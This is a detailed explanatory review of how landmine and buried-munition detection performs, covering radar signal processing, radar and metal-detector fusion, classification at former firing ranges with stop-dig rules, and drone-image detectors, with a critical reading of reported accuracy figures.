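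The figures for plastic may understate how well hand-held detectors would perform in a real minefield. Lekhak and colleagues tested three metal detectors at the site. They chose these detectors because they were available, and warn against treating them as substitutes for specialised mine detectors. The site also contains empty mine casings and 3D-printed munitions, whereas a live plastic mine usually has some metal in its fuze. A deminer with a purpose-built detector would probably find more than 10% of live plastic mines.

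The radar on the cart may also have been at a disadvantage because of its long wavelength. Longer waves penetrate farther but resolve small objects less well. The radar operated at 400 megahertz, according to the data catalogue of the Demining Research Community, the non-profit that runs the site. In soil where radio waves travel 10 centimetres per nanosecond, the wavelength at that frequency is 25 centimetres, which is more than the width of most anti-personnel mines. *Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* used 2 gigahertz, which gives a wavelength of 5 centimetres in the same soil.

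The gap between the cart and the drone also can't be attributed to height alone. The catalogue lists a different antenna for the drone, which flew half a metre above a second plot where the team had reburied the same items. Dense silty clay, which absorbs radar strongly, began 6 to 8 centimetres down in that plot, compared with 18 centimetres in the first. The number of plastic targets was also small. If there were 27, for example, 55.6% would be 15 targets, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 75%.

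The results are probably too favourable, because an analyst applying the index already knows where each target is and judges whether the signal there stands out, while a team searching an unknown field has to notice the signal first. The percentages are therefore closer to the share of items that left a visible trace than to the share a team would find.

A trial in Ukraine looks much more encouraging for drones. Kryvova and colleagues report that in June 2025 a drone-mounted radar called FindMine found every target at a site where the items had been buried for more than six months. However, its developers claim only that it can detect buried metallic mines in dry, uniform soil with low vegetation, and they do not make the same claim for plastic mines. Wet soil increased the number of false positives, and the drone crashed after someone interfered with its satellite navigation. The result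 is consistent with the 18.2% in Oklahoma because the two tests used different targets.

### From radar echo to alarm

Most of the machine-learning research has used radar, which makes sense because metal detectors are poor at finding plastic. Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*, searched seven databases and selected 100 peer-reviewed studies that applied machine learning to real data. Of these, 59 used ground-penetrating radar, 27 used metal detectors, including magnetometers, and 16 used images. Some studies used more than one sensor.

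Turning a radar signal into an alarm takes several steps. Malof, Reichman and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection*, ran all of them on data from a row of antennas on the front of a vehicle. The vehicle made 90 passes over 13 test lanes at two sites in the United States, scanning a total of 120,000 square metres. The lanes held 659 buried threats, and the vehicle passed over a threat 4,552 times in total.

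**Traces and slices.** At each position, an antenna records one trace, or A-scan, showing the strength of the echoes over time. Consecutive traces placed side by side form a vertical slice through the ground, or B-scan, and neighbouring slices form a three-dimensional block. A small object appears in a slice as a downward-opening curve, because the antenna picks it up before and after passing directly over it. For an object at depth d, with the antenna a distance x to one side, the echo arrives after

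t = 2√(d² + x²) / v,

where v is the speed of the wave. With a mine 10 centimetres deep and a wave travelling at 10 centimetres per nanosecond, the echo takes 2 nanoseconds from directly above and 2.8 nanoseconds from 10 centimetres to the side. The equation describes a hyperbola, and most radar software searches for that shape. Stones and roots can produce it too.

To remove the ground reflection, software estimates when the surface echo arrives in each radar trace, shifts the traces so that these echoes line up, and deletes everything up to that point. If the estimate is too late, the software also deletes part of a shallow mine's echo, and if it is too early, some of the surface echo remains and can resemble an object. *Ground tracking for improved landmine detection in a GPR system* (Tang, Torrione and colleagues, 2025) is about following the surface more accurately as the vehicle moves.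 After removing the surface echo, the software usually rescales the data at each depth by subtracting the local average and dividing by the local variation, so that a faint echo from a deep object can stand out.

**Prescreening.** A moving vehicle collects too much data for slow analysis of every point, so a fast algorithm, the prescreener, picks out suspicious places, and only those go on to the next stage. Malof and colleagues combined a prescreener that looks for unusually strong echoes with one that looks for curved shapes, and the combination worked better than either alone. At the chosen setting, it flagged 4,372 of the 4,552 encounters (96%).

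The later stages never examine the other 180, so even a perfect classifier would miss 4%. That is ten times the miss rate that the 99.6% goal for humanitarian clearance allows, but the US Army funded this work, and a military search has different aims. A lower prescreening threshold might recover some of the 180, but it would also pass more false alarms to the classifier. When a developer reports only the classifier's detection rate, a buyer should ask how many mines reached the classifier.

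**Feature extraction.** The software then reduces the small block of data around each alarm to a list of numbers. One method that Malof and colleagues tested counts edges by direction, because the two sides of a hyperbola slope in opposite directions. Another applies 36 filters of different orientations and scales to each of four slices, which gives 144 numbers per alarm.

**Classification.** A classifier turns those numbers into a score. Kischelewski and colleagues found 39 studies with neural networks, 27 with support vector machines and 11 with hidden Markov models. These work quite differently:

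- A support vector machine treats each alarm as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. In training, it finds the boundary that separates mines from other objects with the widest margin, and then scores a new alarm by which side it falls on and how far from the boundary.
- A hidden Markov model reads a slice as a sequence. As the antenna crosses a mine, the echo rises towards the top of the hyperbola and then falls. The model assigns each position to a state such as "background", "rising" or "falling", and the score reflects how much better a sequence with a mine explains the data than background alone.
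- A convolutional network learns its own filters from labelled slices, so nobody has to design the features. In exchange, it usually needs more examples, and its reasons for a score are harder to inspect.

In the test by Malof and colleagues, none of the four classifiers was best at every false-alarm rate. Deep threats were much harder to detect, and the classifier with 144 features had a clear advantage in finding them. Multiplying the four scores together gave better results than any single classifier at all false-alarm rates, so the classifiers must have been making partly different errors. More complex models do not always do better. Kischelewski and colleagues note that many researchers get equal or better results from simpler methods, whose output is also easier to explain.

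Other approaches skip part of this sequence. *Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* trains a network only on scans of mine-free ground. The network compresses and then reconstructs each scan, and poor reconstruction indicates a buried object. The method needs no examples of mines, but the training ground must be known to be clear, since the network would learn to treat any mine there as normal. Lambot, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) note in *Model-Based GPR Landmine Detection Using Full-Wave Inversion* that the usual filtering and hyperbola detection are difficult to automate on a moving platform. They instead fit a physical model of the radar wave to the measured signal.

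### Combining radar with a metal detector

Fourteen of the 100 studies in the review combine sensors, and most of those pair radar with a metal detector. The pairing is attractive because the instruments respond to different properties. A nail can produce a metal detector signal like a mine's, but it is a poor radar target. Lekhak and colleagues note that detectors combining induction with radar have reduced false alarms.

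The effect of adding radar on misses depends on how the team combines it with the metal detector. In the hypothetical hectare from the first section, the metal detector responded to 19 of the 20 mines and 1,900 of the 2,500 harmless objects. Suppose the team checks each of those locations with a radar that responds to 90% of mines and 20% of scrap, and digs only where the radar also responds. It would dig up 380 pieces of scrap instead of 1,900, but it would recover only about 17 mines on average. At $100 a hole, the team would save about $152,000 and leave an average of 1.9 more mines in the ground, so the radar check is worthwhile only if a missed mine costs less than about $80,000.

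If the team instead digs wherever either instrument responds, it recovers 19.9 mines on average. It also digs up 120 more pieces of scrap, plus any stones and roots that produce a radar echo but no metal signal.

A more flexible method combines the strength of both signals. If the instruments err independently for a given type of object, then

odds of a mine = prior odds × R(metal) × R(radar),

where each R is how many times more likely the reading is for a mine than for scrap. In the hectare, the odds after a metal-detector report are 19 to 1,900, or 1 to 100. No radar response occurs for 10% of mines and 80% of scrap, so R(radar) is 0.125 and the odds fall to 1 to 800. With a loss of $1 million per missed mine, the threshold for digging was 1 in 10,000, so the team should still dig.

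The team could leave such an object in the ground only if a missing radar response were at least 100 times as likely for scrap as for a mine. If the radar gives no response for 80% of scrap, it can miss at most 0.8% of mines, so it must detect at least 99.2%. The Oklahoma cart detected only 55.6% of plastic targets. Adding radar can therefore help a team decide where to dig first, or find mines that the metal detector missed, long before it is reliable enough to justify leaving a metal detector signal undug.

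As with the successive searches in the previous section, the metal detector and the radar probably do not miss mines independently, because depth weakens both signals. The formula then underestimates the chance that a mine is present when neither instrument detects one.

### Tests on unfamiliar ground

A model can score well by learning the peculiarities of one test site. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. *How do we choose the best model* distinguishes splits by region, lane and site. With a regional split, test soil may lie right beside training soil. Holding out a whole site much more closely matches what a demining team faces in a new district.

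Malof and colleagues held out one lane at a time for testing, so that the vehicle's repeated passes over the same buried object would not appear in both training and test data. But they still trained each model on other lanes at the same site, with similar soil and the same radar. They also removed the false-alarm values from their published curves because the radar system was proprietary, so readers can compare the algorithms with each other but cannot tell how many false stops any of them would cause.

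*Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* includes a harder but very small test, in which the researchers buried 17 objects in two sand pits, each 1 by 2 metres, one dry and the other damp. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.93 when they trained and tested in the same pit, but only above 0.81 when they trained in one and tested in the other. At those lower limits, the chance that an empty slice scores higher than a slice with an object in it rises from 7% to 19%, though the researchers describe the method as robust to the change. The objects included cans and a plastic bottle as well as mines, so the test measured whether the method could find buried objects, not whether it could tell which were dangerous.

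*Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026) also trains an autoencoder on normal ground and tests it on new soil, though its targets are tunnels, which are much larger than mines. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the autoencoder detected all 29 tunnel crossings, while the best measure without machine learning missed nine. With the same threshold at sites not used in training, false alarms were 1.6% of radar windows on soil similar to the training site but 9.3% on irrigated soil. Recalibrating with a short survey of the irrigated ground lowered them to 4.2%. Retraining the model there gave 3.6%, which was not a significant further improvement.

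This suggests that a new threshold can fix much of the false-alarm problem without a new model. The researchers could not test detection in the irrigated soil, so it remains unclear whether misses rise as well. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms in wet ground will also suppress some real echoes, which are already weakened by absorption. A team that recalibrates only on mine-free ground would see false alarms fall but would not detect the extra misses.

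Neural networks trained on metal-detector data may transfer to new sites better than those trained on radar data. Kischelewski and colleagues report that they generally work well across test sites, perhaps because a metal object's response depends less on the surrounding soil than a radar echo does. The network in *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* found every munition in its test, but the test was easier than many real fields because the munitions lay at least 5 metres apart and their signals did not overlap.

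Results from different radar studies remain hard to compare because detection and false-alarm rates depend on the soil and on the construction, size, layout and depth of the targets, as Talbott, Rosen and Koehn explain in *Standardized Down-Looking Ground-Penetrating Radar (DLGPR) Data Collections*. Simulation adds to the problem. Most work on recognising mines relies on simulated radar scans, according to *HoloMine* (2025), which itself presents a synthetic dataset. Kischelewski and colleagues exclude purely simulated studies from their review, so its 100 papers are the better-grounded part of the field, but they still call for realistic tests on standardised data.

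The Oklahoma datasets are public, so developers can now test competing software on the same measurements. Baur, Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data from a single site are not enough to determine how soil type affects detection, so developers would still need data from elsewhere before relying on the results in a different soil.

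## Classifying buried metal and leaving some of it in the ground

The software described so far mostly helps teams decide where to dig. At former US military ranges, analysts also use software to decide which detected metal objects can stay buried, a technique called advanced geophysical classification. If the analysis shows that an object is scrap, the crew leaves it, and someone may later build on top of it.

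Scrap is the reason for taking this risk. Decades of firing leave a range full of shell fragments, and ITRC's *Geophysical Classification for Munitions Response* (2014), a fact sheet from a US coalition of state regulators, reports that crews typically dig up hundreds of metal items for each munition. More than 99% of the digs are therefore needless. At the time, over 4,900 American sites needed work, with an estimated cost of $13 billion and a completion date of 2100. In ITRC's cost model, a crew that can leave 75% of the detected objects in the ground clears about twice the area for the same money.

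### Measuring the shape of a buried object

The Intergovernmental Data Quality Task Force's *Munitions Response QAPP Toolkit Module 2* (2023), guidance written by federal and state officials, works through the procedure for a fictional site called Camp Example. A crew first removes metal from the surface, then sweeps the entire area with an ordinary induction detector and marks every place where the signal exceeds a set level. At Camp Example that level is 11.7 millivolts, the signal expected from a 60-millimetre mortar bomb lying on its side 45 centimetres down. A munition that gives a weaker signal never reaches the classification stage.

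The crew then returns to each anomaly and holds a more elaborate sensor still over it for 30 to 90 seconds. This cued measurement is needed because an ordinary detector has a single transmitting coil, and a small object near the surface can give it much the same signal as a large one deeper down. One common sensor, TEMTADS, has four transmitting coils, each with a receiver that measures the returning field in three directions. *AGC-QAPP Appendix A* (2016), a set of model procedures from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how the coils fire in turn while all 12 receiver channels record the fading response. This produces 48 decay curves for each anomaly.

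Software then works backwards from the curves to an object that could have produced them, a calculation known as inversion. It treats the object as a point that responds with different strength along three perpendicular axes. These strengths are the object's polarizabilities, β₁, β₂ and β₃, and each fades over time after the transmitter switches off. For any pair of coils, the model predicts

signal(t) = g · P(t) · h,

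where h is the transmitter's field at the object, g is the receiver's sensitivity to a source at that position, and P(t) is a 3 × 3 matrix that combines the three polarizabilities with the object's orientation. The software adjusts position, orientation and polarizabilities until the predictions fit the measurements as closely as possible.

The resulting curves give a rough idea of the object's shape. A shell or mortar bomb has one strong response along its length and two weaker, equal ones across it. A flat plate has two strong responses and one weak one, and an irregular fragment usually has three different ones. Thick metal also responds for longer than thin metal, which helps distinguish an intact shell from a piece of sheet steel.

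An object's polarizabilities depend very little on where it lies, so analysts can measure a munition once on a test stand and use the result to recognise the same type at another depth, angle or site. Radar has no equivalent, because the echo from a mine changes with the soil around it.

### From curves to a dig list

The software compares each anomaly's curves with a library of known munitions and gives the best match a score between 0 and 1. EPA's procedure averages four comparisons that weight the strongest curve and the ratios between the curves differently, so the score reflects both size and shape. Analysts provisionally treat anomalies scoring below about 0.8 as scrap. The score measures resemblance and is not a probability, so analysts cannot compare it directly with the c/L threshold.

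A library contains only the munitions that somebody has measured. To catch other types, analysts look for objects whose curves suggest they are large, symmetrical and thick-walled. They also look for clusters, which are groups of anomalies that resemble each other but don't match the library. Many near-identical objects probably came from the same factory, so the crew digs up a few to find out what they are. If they are hazardous, analysts add their signature to the library and rerun the matching for the whole site.

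The results of these early excavations, called calibration digs, also help the analyst set the final cut-off. *Live Site Classification Demonstration* (Goggin, Atkinson and Gamey, 2018) describes their use at a former ammunition plant in Joliet, Illinois. The first cluster analysis was mostly inconclusive, with most objects in one large, diffuse group. The objects chosen for calibration included two fuzes, whose responses faded in a visibly different way from those of the fragments. The analyst added the fuzes to the library and repeated the matching.

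The analyst then ranks all the anomalies from most to least likely to be a target of interest. Seequent's *Classification of Unexploded Ordnance*, a poster from a maker of classification software, divides such a list into four groups:

- **Cannot analyse:** the measurement did not produce a usable model of the object, so the crew digs.
- **High-confidence target of interest:** the object looks like a munition, so the crew digs.
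- **Cannot decide:** the model is usable but the evidence is ambiguous, so the crew digs here too.
- **High-confidence scrap:** the crew leaves the object in the ground.

Digging up the inconclusive objects costs money, so a company paid to reduce excavation might be tempted to leave them. That would have been dangerous at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. According to SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, crews there recovered 26 targets of interest besides the planted test items. Analysts had been confident about 19 of them but had marked the other seven "can't decide", along with four of the planted items. If the crews had dug only the high-confidence targets, they would have left more than a quarter of the 26 in the ground.

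The rules on data quality are also stricter for objects that will stay buried. At Camp Example, the modelled position of an object must be within 40 centimetres of the sensor's centre. If it is farther away, the crew may have measured the wrong thing and normally has to follow up, for example by measuring again. But if the analyst has already classed the object as a target of interest, no new measurement is necessary, because excavation will show what is there.

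### Where to stop digging

The stop-dig threshold is the point on the ranked list below which the crew leaves everything in the ground. A poor choice is hard to correct once the crew has left. Adelson writes that "Decisions are final – there is no next step" in *Munitions Response Quality Assurance Project Plan Toolkit*, a slide presentation on the 2023 guidance.

One approach is to work down the list and stop after a long enough run of scrap. Beran and Zelt (2014), in *Setting the stop dig point for unexploded ordnance remediation*, propose this rule and a method for choosing the run's length based on the site's difficulty. Difficulty matters because a poor classifier leaves munitions scattered thinly through the lower part of the list. Suppose 1 in 100 of the objects there is a munition, in random order. The chance of digging 200 in a row and finding only scrap is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.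 For a run of 300, the chance is about 5%.

The 2023 guidance uses a fixed number of verification digs in its example. After digging everything above the initial threshold, the crew continues down the list until it has dug 200 objects in a row beyond the last munition. If one of these digs turns up a munition, the project team investigates the cause, moves the threshold and restarts the count from that munition.

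Verification digs check the part of the list where the classifier is least certain. They cannot reveal a munition that the analyst confidently mistook for scrap and ranked near the bottom, so the guidance requires another 200 digs, called validation digs, among the rejected objects. The team first picks any objects that raise questions, then chooses the rest at random. Finding a munition in a validation dig is much more serious than finding one near the threshold, because it means the ranking has failed. Under EPA's procedure, it counts as a "serious systemic failure" and all work stops.

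Treated as a simple count, 200 random digs without a munition are fairly weak evidence. They show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1.5% of the rejected objects are munitions. If the crew left 2,000 objects in the ground, nearly 30 of them could be munitions, and if it left 20,000, about 300 could be. These are upper limits, and the real numbers are probably far lower. Still, 1.5% is 150 times the 1 in 10,000 threshold from the earlier example. The team also makes the same 200 validation digs in each area it assesses as a unit, whatever the area's size.

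The digs also test the analyst's predictions. Before the crew excavates a rejected object, the analyst has to explain why they rejected it, for instance because it is a thin plate or too small to be a munition. If 200 objects in a row have the predicted size and shape, the physical model is evidently working on that site. This is good evidence about ordinary scrap but much weaker evidence about rare cases, such as a munition hidden beneath a fragment.

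Mistakes can also happen after a correct classification. According to EPA, when a crew finds a small item near the surface where the analyst predicted a larger, deeper one, the crew has usually stopped digging too soon and left the larger item in the hole. Under the 2023 guidance, the crew therefore puts the sensor back over each hole to check that the original signal is gone.

### Results at former ranges

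SERDP-ESTCP, which ran the main series of demonstrations, reports that on most sites classification can identify every target of interest and reject 70–95% of the scrap. ITRC reports a wider range for the same series, which began in 2007 and went roughly from easy sites to hard ones. The first site, Camp Sibert in Alabama, had favourable terrain, one type of munition and one main type of scrap. Later sites had between three and 21 types of munition, and at some of them analysts could reject only 50–70% of the scrap while still finding every target.

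At the former Camp Beale in California, crews excavated everything, which let ITRC calculate that classification would have cut the number of needless digs by 78%, from 1,310 to 285.

Weston Solutions, an engineering company, ran two more of the demonstrations. At Andersen Air Force Base on Guam, it measured 1,195 anomalies, and SERDP-ESTCP reports that it identified all targets of interest and reduced clutter digs by 81%. At the Southwestern Proving Ground in Arkansas, it took cued measurements of 2,116 anomalies, identified 100% of the targets and reduced clutter digs by 83%, but it excavated only 1,398 anomalies. These figures suggest that the other 718 stayed in the ground. If so, the 100% applies only to what the crew dug up, and nobody knows whether any of the remaining anomalies was a munition.

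Goggin and colleagues measured 2,491 anomalies on about an acre of the same proving ground. They missed no targets and rejected about 87% of the clutter. However, some small and relatively deep munitions came late in the ranking, and they were on the dig list because an analyst had checked every set of curves and added symmetrical objects by hand. A purely automatic cut-off could have left them in the ground.

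Joliet was much harder. The army had burned and blown up surplus munitions nearby, and many of the targets were fuzes about the same size and shape as the fragments around them. Goggin and colleagues produced two lists:

| List | Targets of interest found | Clutter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly automatic | 95% or 100% | 22% |
| With manual changes | 88% | 65% |

The first row has two detection figures because the researchers report no misses in their summary but 95% detection in their results section. Either way, no setting they tried came close to the performance at the proving ground. Rejecting most of the scrap meant leaving about a tenth of the targets in the ground.

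Their cost figures show why analysts might accept such a list. A cued measurement cost at least $20 per anomaly, and the analysis cost at least another $18. If a dig costs $100, as in the earlier examples, classification saves money only when it rejects more than 38% of the anomalies. The mostly automatic list at Joliet would therefore have cost more than digging everything up. At 80% rejection, the total cost falls by 42%, which fits the researchers' estimate of 30–50%. Analysts therefore have a financial incentive to reject more objects where munitions are hardest to tell from scrap.

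### What happened in dense scrap at Fort Ord

Parts of the former Fort Ord in California contain a great deal of buried metal and munitions with sensitive fuzes. Fort Ord Cleanup's *Munitions with Sensitive Fuzes Field Study* compared results at different densities of buried metal. It used a sensor called OPTEMA on Range 48 and the MetalMapper 2x2, a commercial design based on TEMTADS, in Unit 23. KEMRON, a contractor, planned in *Field Work Variance No. 12* to dig up every anomaly above the detection threshold, whatever its classification, so the study could count misses.

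| Area | Anomalies per acre | Targets of interest correctly classified | Clutter rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 23, A | 725 | 100% | 88% |
| Unit 23, B | 1,116 | 100% | 88% |
| Unit 23, D | 2,065 | 100% | 52% |
| Unit 23, C | 2,082 | 100% | 86% |
| Range 48, 1 | 2,900 | 80% | 81% |
| Range 48, 2 | 5,600 | 26% | 43% |

In the densest area, classification did worse than chance. A crew following it would have dug up 57% of the clutter but only 26% of the targets. Digging up a random 57% of the anomalies would have found about twice as many targets.

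The study describes classification as viable at up to 2,900 anomalies per acre, but at that density the method missed one in five targets, and the study's success criterion was to identify all of them. Suppose a site has 1,000 anomalies, five of them munitions. If classification performed as it did at Range 48, the crew would leave one munition and about 806 pieces of scrap in the ground. At $100 a dig and $38 per classification, this would save about $43,000 compared with digging up every anomaly, so classification makes sense only if a missed munition costs less than that.

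Dense scrap causes misses because signals from neighbouring objects overlap. If 2,900 objects lie at random in an acre, the average distance from one to its nearest neighbour is about 60 centimetres, and with 5,600 objects it is 43 centimetres. The TEMTADS array is 80 centimetres wide, so a sensor of that size would often measure two or more objects at once. The software can fit models with several objects, but according to EPA's procedure, models with different numbers of objects can match the same data closely. A shell next to two fragments may therefore look like three fragments.

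Density may not explain the whole difference between Range 48 and Unit 23, because the sensors were different. KEMRON's *Advanced Geophysical Classification* describes using data that OPTEMA recorded while moving to narrow 412 anomalies at Fort Ord to 129, of which 44 were munitions or inert items resembling them. Data from a moving sensor are usually noisier than a stationary measurement. The contractor's figures leave out any misses, because they do not include the number of munitions among the 283 rejected anomalies.

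In Area D of Unit 23, the background response varied across the ground, which made scrap harder to recognise. The share of clutter that analysts rejected fell to 52%, but they still found every target. The difficulty led to extra digging rather than the missed munitions seen on Range 48.

Teams can deal with dense areas by removing some of the metal first. At Camp Example, the contractor does this wherever there are more than 3,500 anomalies per acre, then maps the area again. That limit is only an example and is for stationary measurements with a different sensor, but it is higher than the density at which a fifth of the targets at Range 48 were lost. A team would need to test the limit locally before relying on it.

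Weak signals and unfamiliar munitions also cause misses. The deeper a small munition is buried, the more noise distorts its curves, until they no longer match the library. If a site contains only one munition of an unlisted type, its curves form no cluster with others, and the analyst has no reason to dig it up unless it looks large, symmetrical and thick-walled.

The older method of digging at every tone from a hand-held detector also misses munitions. The Intergovernmental Data Quality Task Force, drawing on a 2006 review, gives it a detection probability of only 50–72%. A site cleared without classification can therefore still contain more munitions than one where a good classifier missed a few percent. However, part of the advantage comes from the digital map, and a team could dig up every anomaly on the same map, which would have recovered the missing fifth on Range 48.

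### Learned classifiers

Much of this process involves little machine learning. The inversion is based on physics, the library consists of measurements, and an analyst sets the cut-off. Researchers have also tried learned classifiers. SERDP-ESTCP describes one that used genetic programming, which builds a classification formula by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate formulas. At Camp Sibert, its first classification was nearly perfect. At the more difficult Camp San Luis Obispo in California, its performance improved after the researchers chose more objects to dig up and rebuilt the model with the results.

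Newer networks have not yet shown a clear advantage. The one in *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs*, described earlier, only matched a physics-based method, and the test did not include the overlapping signals that make classification harder at dense sites. A learned classifier might do better at those sites, but it would need many examples of munitions lying close to scrap, and someone would have to dig those up first.

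### Why the method suits ranges better than minefields

Old firing ranges are close to ideal for classification because the munitions are mostly thick, symmetrical pieces of steel, unlike most fragments, and military records often show which types the army fired there. Plastic mines would be harder to classify because the few metal parts in their fuzes would have curves like those of other small scrap, a problem that the analysts at Joliet could not solve. A mine with no detectable metal would not appear on the list, and improvised devices vary too much for a library to cover them well.

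The measurement is also harder to make in a minefield, because someone has to push or tow a sensor across the whole area and then hold it over each anomaly, at the risk of setting off a mine. Steep ground and dense vegetation limit the method even on ranges. ITRC noted in 2014 that nobody was yet using these sensors from the air or under water. Seawater makes the measurement harder because it conducts electricity and so produces its own response to the transmitter.

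Former battlefields often contain both kinds of hazard. Classification could reduce the number of fragments that a team digs up there while looking for shells. But like APEX, the library-matching detector from the previous section, it would not find a PFM-1, so the team would still need another way to search for plastic mines before anyone could use the land.

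## Detecting surface mines in drone imagery

A camera can find plastic mines that induction detectors miss, as long as the mines are still exposed. In the Oklahoma comparison, drone photographs showed 94.8% of the objects on the surface, but the analysts knew where to look. Software that has to find the mines itself works well on ground that resembles its training images and much worse elsewhere. For a survey team, this drop in performance probably matters more than the choice of camera or algorithm.

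### From photograph to map

A mine has to cover enough pixels for its shape to show. If a camera points straight down from height h, with a field of view θ and N pixels across the image, each pixel covers a strip of ground

2h · tan(θ/2) / N

wide. Gallagher and Oughton (2025), in *AMLID*, a public collection of drone images of 21 inert mines, used a thermal camera with a 45° field of view and 336 pixels across. From 5 metres up, each of its pixels covers about 1.2 centimetres, so a PFM-1, which is roughly 12 centimetres wide, would be 10 pixels wide. From 20 metres it would be two or three pixels wide. Flying lower has a price, because the camera then covers a strip of ground 4 metres wide instead of 17.

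The right height for a drone depends on its camera. Agrawal-Chung and Moin (2024), in *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset*, filmed scale models of two Russian surface mines and found them barely visible from 10 metres, but their video was 1080p at most. Binghamton University (2026), whose researchers look for PFM-1 mines, gives 10 or 20 metres as a suitable height.

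Detail can also be lost after the flight, when photographs are shrunk to fit a detector. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding surface mines in colour images, mostly used detectors that work on images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph to that size reduces a 30-pixel mine to about 5 pixels. Teams can avoid this by cutting the photograph into tiles.

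Many teams first stitch overlapping photographs into one map that shows each mine once, at known coordinates. Stitching needs a lot of computing power and can blur small objects, so Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, ran their detector on the raw photographs. Overlapping photographs give the software several chances to detect the same mine, but the repeated detections then have to be merged.

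Before training, people draw a box around every mine they can see in thousands of images. Gallagher and Oughton tried to automate this step with tools built on a standard dataset of everyday objects, but the tools did not work for mines, so the researchers labelled everything by hand. A second person checked a random 10% of the images.

The trained detector then outputs boxes of its own, each with a type of mine and a score. The main designs get there in different ways:

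- **YOLO** ("You Only Look Once") passes the image through a convolutional network once and predicts boxes and scores for all parts of it at the same time. Several boxes often land on the same mine, so most versions keep the one with the highest score and delete any that overlap it heavily.
- **Transformer detectors** start with a fixed number of slots, often a few hundred. Each slot draws on information from the whole image and outputs one box with a score, or a very low score if it has found nothing. During training, the software pairs each labelled mine with exactly one slot, which discourages duplicates.
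- **Faster R-CNN**, an older two-stage design, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each of them. It is slower than YOLO.

Someone also has to choose the score above which a box counts as an alarm. Lekhak and colleagues used the cut-off with the highest F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct reports / (all reports + all real mines).

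Reporting one more object that has probability p of being a mine adds, on average, 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. That raises F1 only if p is more than half of F1. The best detector reached an F1 of 0.88 on familiar scenes, and at that level, maximizing F1 would mean ignoring any object with less than a 44% chance of being a mine. The cost rule with a $1 million loss per miss gave a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Lekhak and colleagues say that field use would need a threshold based on risk, so their recall figures apply to one convenient threshold, and a team could choose a more cautious one.

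Finally, the software converts each box into a position on the ground. It multiplies the box's distance from the image centre by the ground size of a pixel, rotates the result to match the drone's heading and adds the drone's position. Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air*, a summary of Karwandyar's study, gives a mean error of about 1.75 metres. At a height of 20 metres, an unrecorded camera tilt of 5° would cause an error that large. Positions this accurate can show where mines cluster, but a deminer still has to search several square metres around each point.

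### Mean average precision

Most studies of drone imagery summarise a detector with its mean average precision, or mAP. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Compare each reported box with the labelled boxes. The report is correct if the area that the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover.
2. Rank all the reports of one type of mine by score. Work down the list, calculating precision and recall after each report.
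3. Plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision for that type of mine.
4. Take the mean over all types.

This version is mAP@50. A stricter version, mAP@50:95, averages the results at ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so tighter boxes score higher.

Detectors with the same mAP can have very different miss rates. For example, a detector that finds 80% of the mines with no false alarms, but gives the other 20% no box at any score, has an average precision of 0.80. So does a detector that finds every mine with one false alarm for every four mines throughout its ranked list of detections. Lowering the score cut-off far enough lets the team find all the mines with the second detector, but no cut-off stops the first from missing one in five.

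The overlap rule can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a mine is 10 pixels wide and the detector's box is off by two pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is only 47%, so the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm. With pixels of 1.2 centimetres, the box is off by about 3 centimetres, which is close enough for any deminer to find the mine easily.

### What happens on new ground

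In *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines*, Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning that a detector can score much lower on a flight it was not trained on. They trained Faster R-CNN to find PFM-1 mines and the casings that carry them. It scored 99.3% when trained on a random 70% of the data from seven flights and tested on the remaining 30%, but 71.5% when trained on six flights from 2019 and tested on one from 2017. Both figures are mean average precision, though later accounts sometimes describe them as the share of mines found.

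The 99.3% comes from a much easier test, because training and test images from the same flight share the same ground and light. Even the harder test was fairly easy, since the 2017 flight was over rubble and the training flights had also included rubble.

Karwandyar and colleagues found a much larger drop. They photographed an inert PFM-1 on bare ground, gravel, short grass, plant litter and light snow, and collected more than 5,800 images. They trained one YOLO model on these images alone and another on the same images plus COCO, a large public collection of everyday objects. Then they took new photographs at other locations, with other cameras, of the inert mine and of 3D-printed replicas. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, reports these results:

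| Training images | Recall, same collection | Recall, new images | Precision, same collection | Precision, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 only | 93% | 24% | 57% | 74% |
| PFM-1 and COCO | 85% | 14% | 94% | 80% |

In their abstract, Karwandyar and colleagues report a recall of 76–88% before the drop, a range that excludes the 93%. This is probably because the abstract refers to validation images, which developers use to compare versions of a model during training, while the 93% comes from a separate test set drawn from the same collection. Both accounts give 14–24% for the new images, so recall fell by more than 50 percentage points in either case. Pingel told Rock-Torcivia that without separately collected test images it is "easy to get numbers in the 80 or 90 percent range".

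Precision stayed high, which makes the failure hard to notice in the field. If 100 mines were visible, the model trained only on PFM-1s would detect about 24 of them and raise eight false alarms. An operator who checked the alarms would find that three out of four were real and might well conclude that the software was working, because nothing on the screen would mark the other 76 mines.

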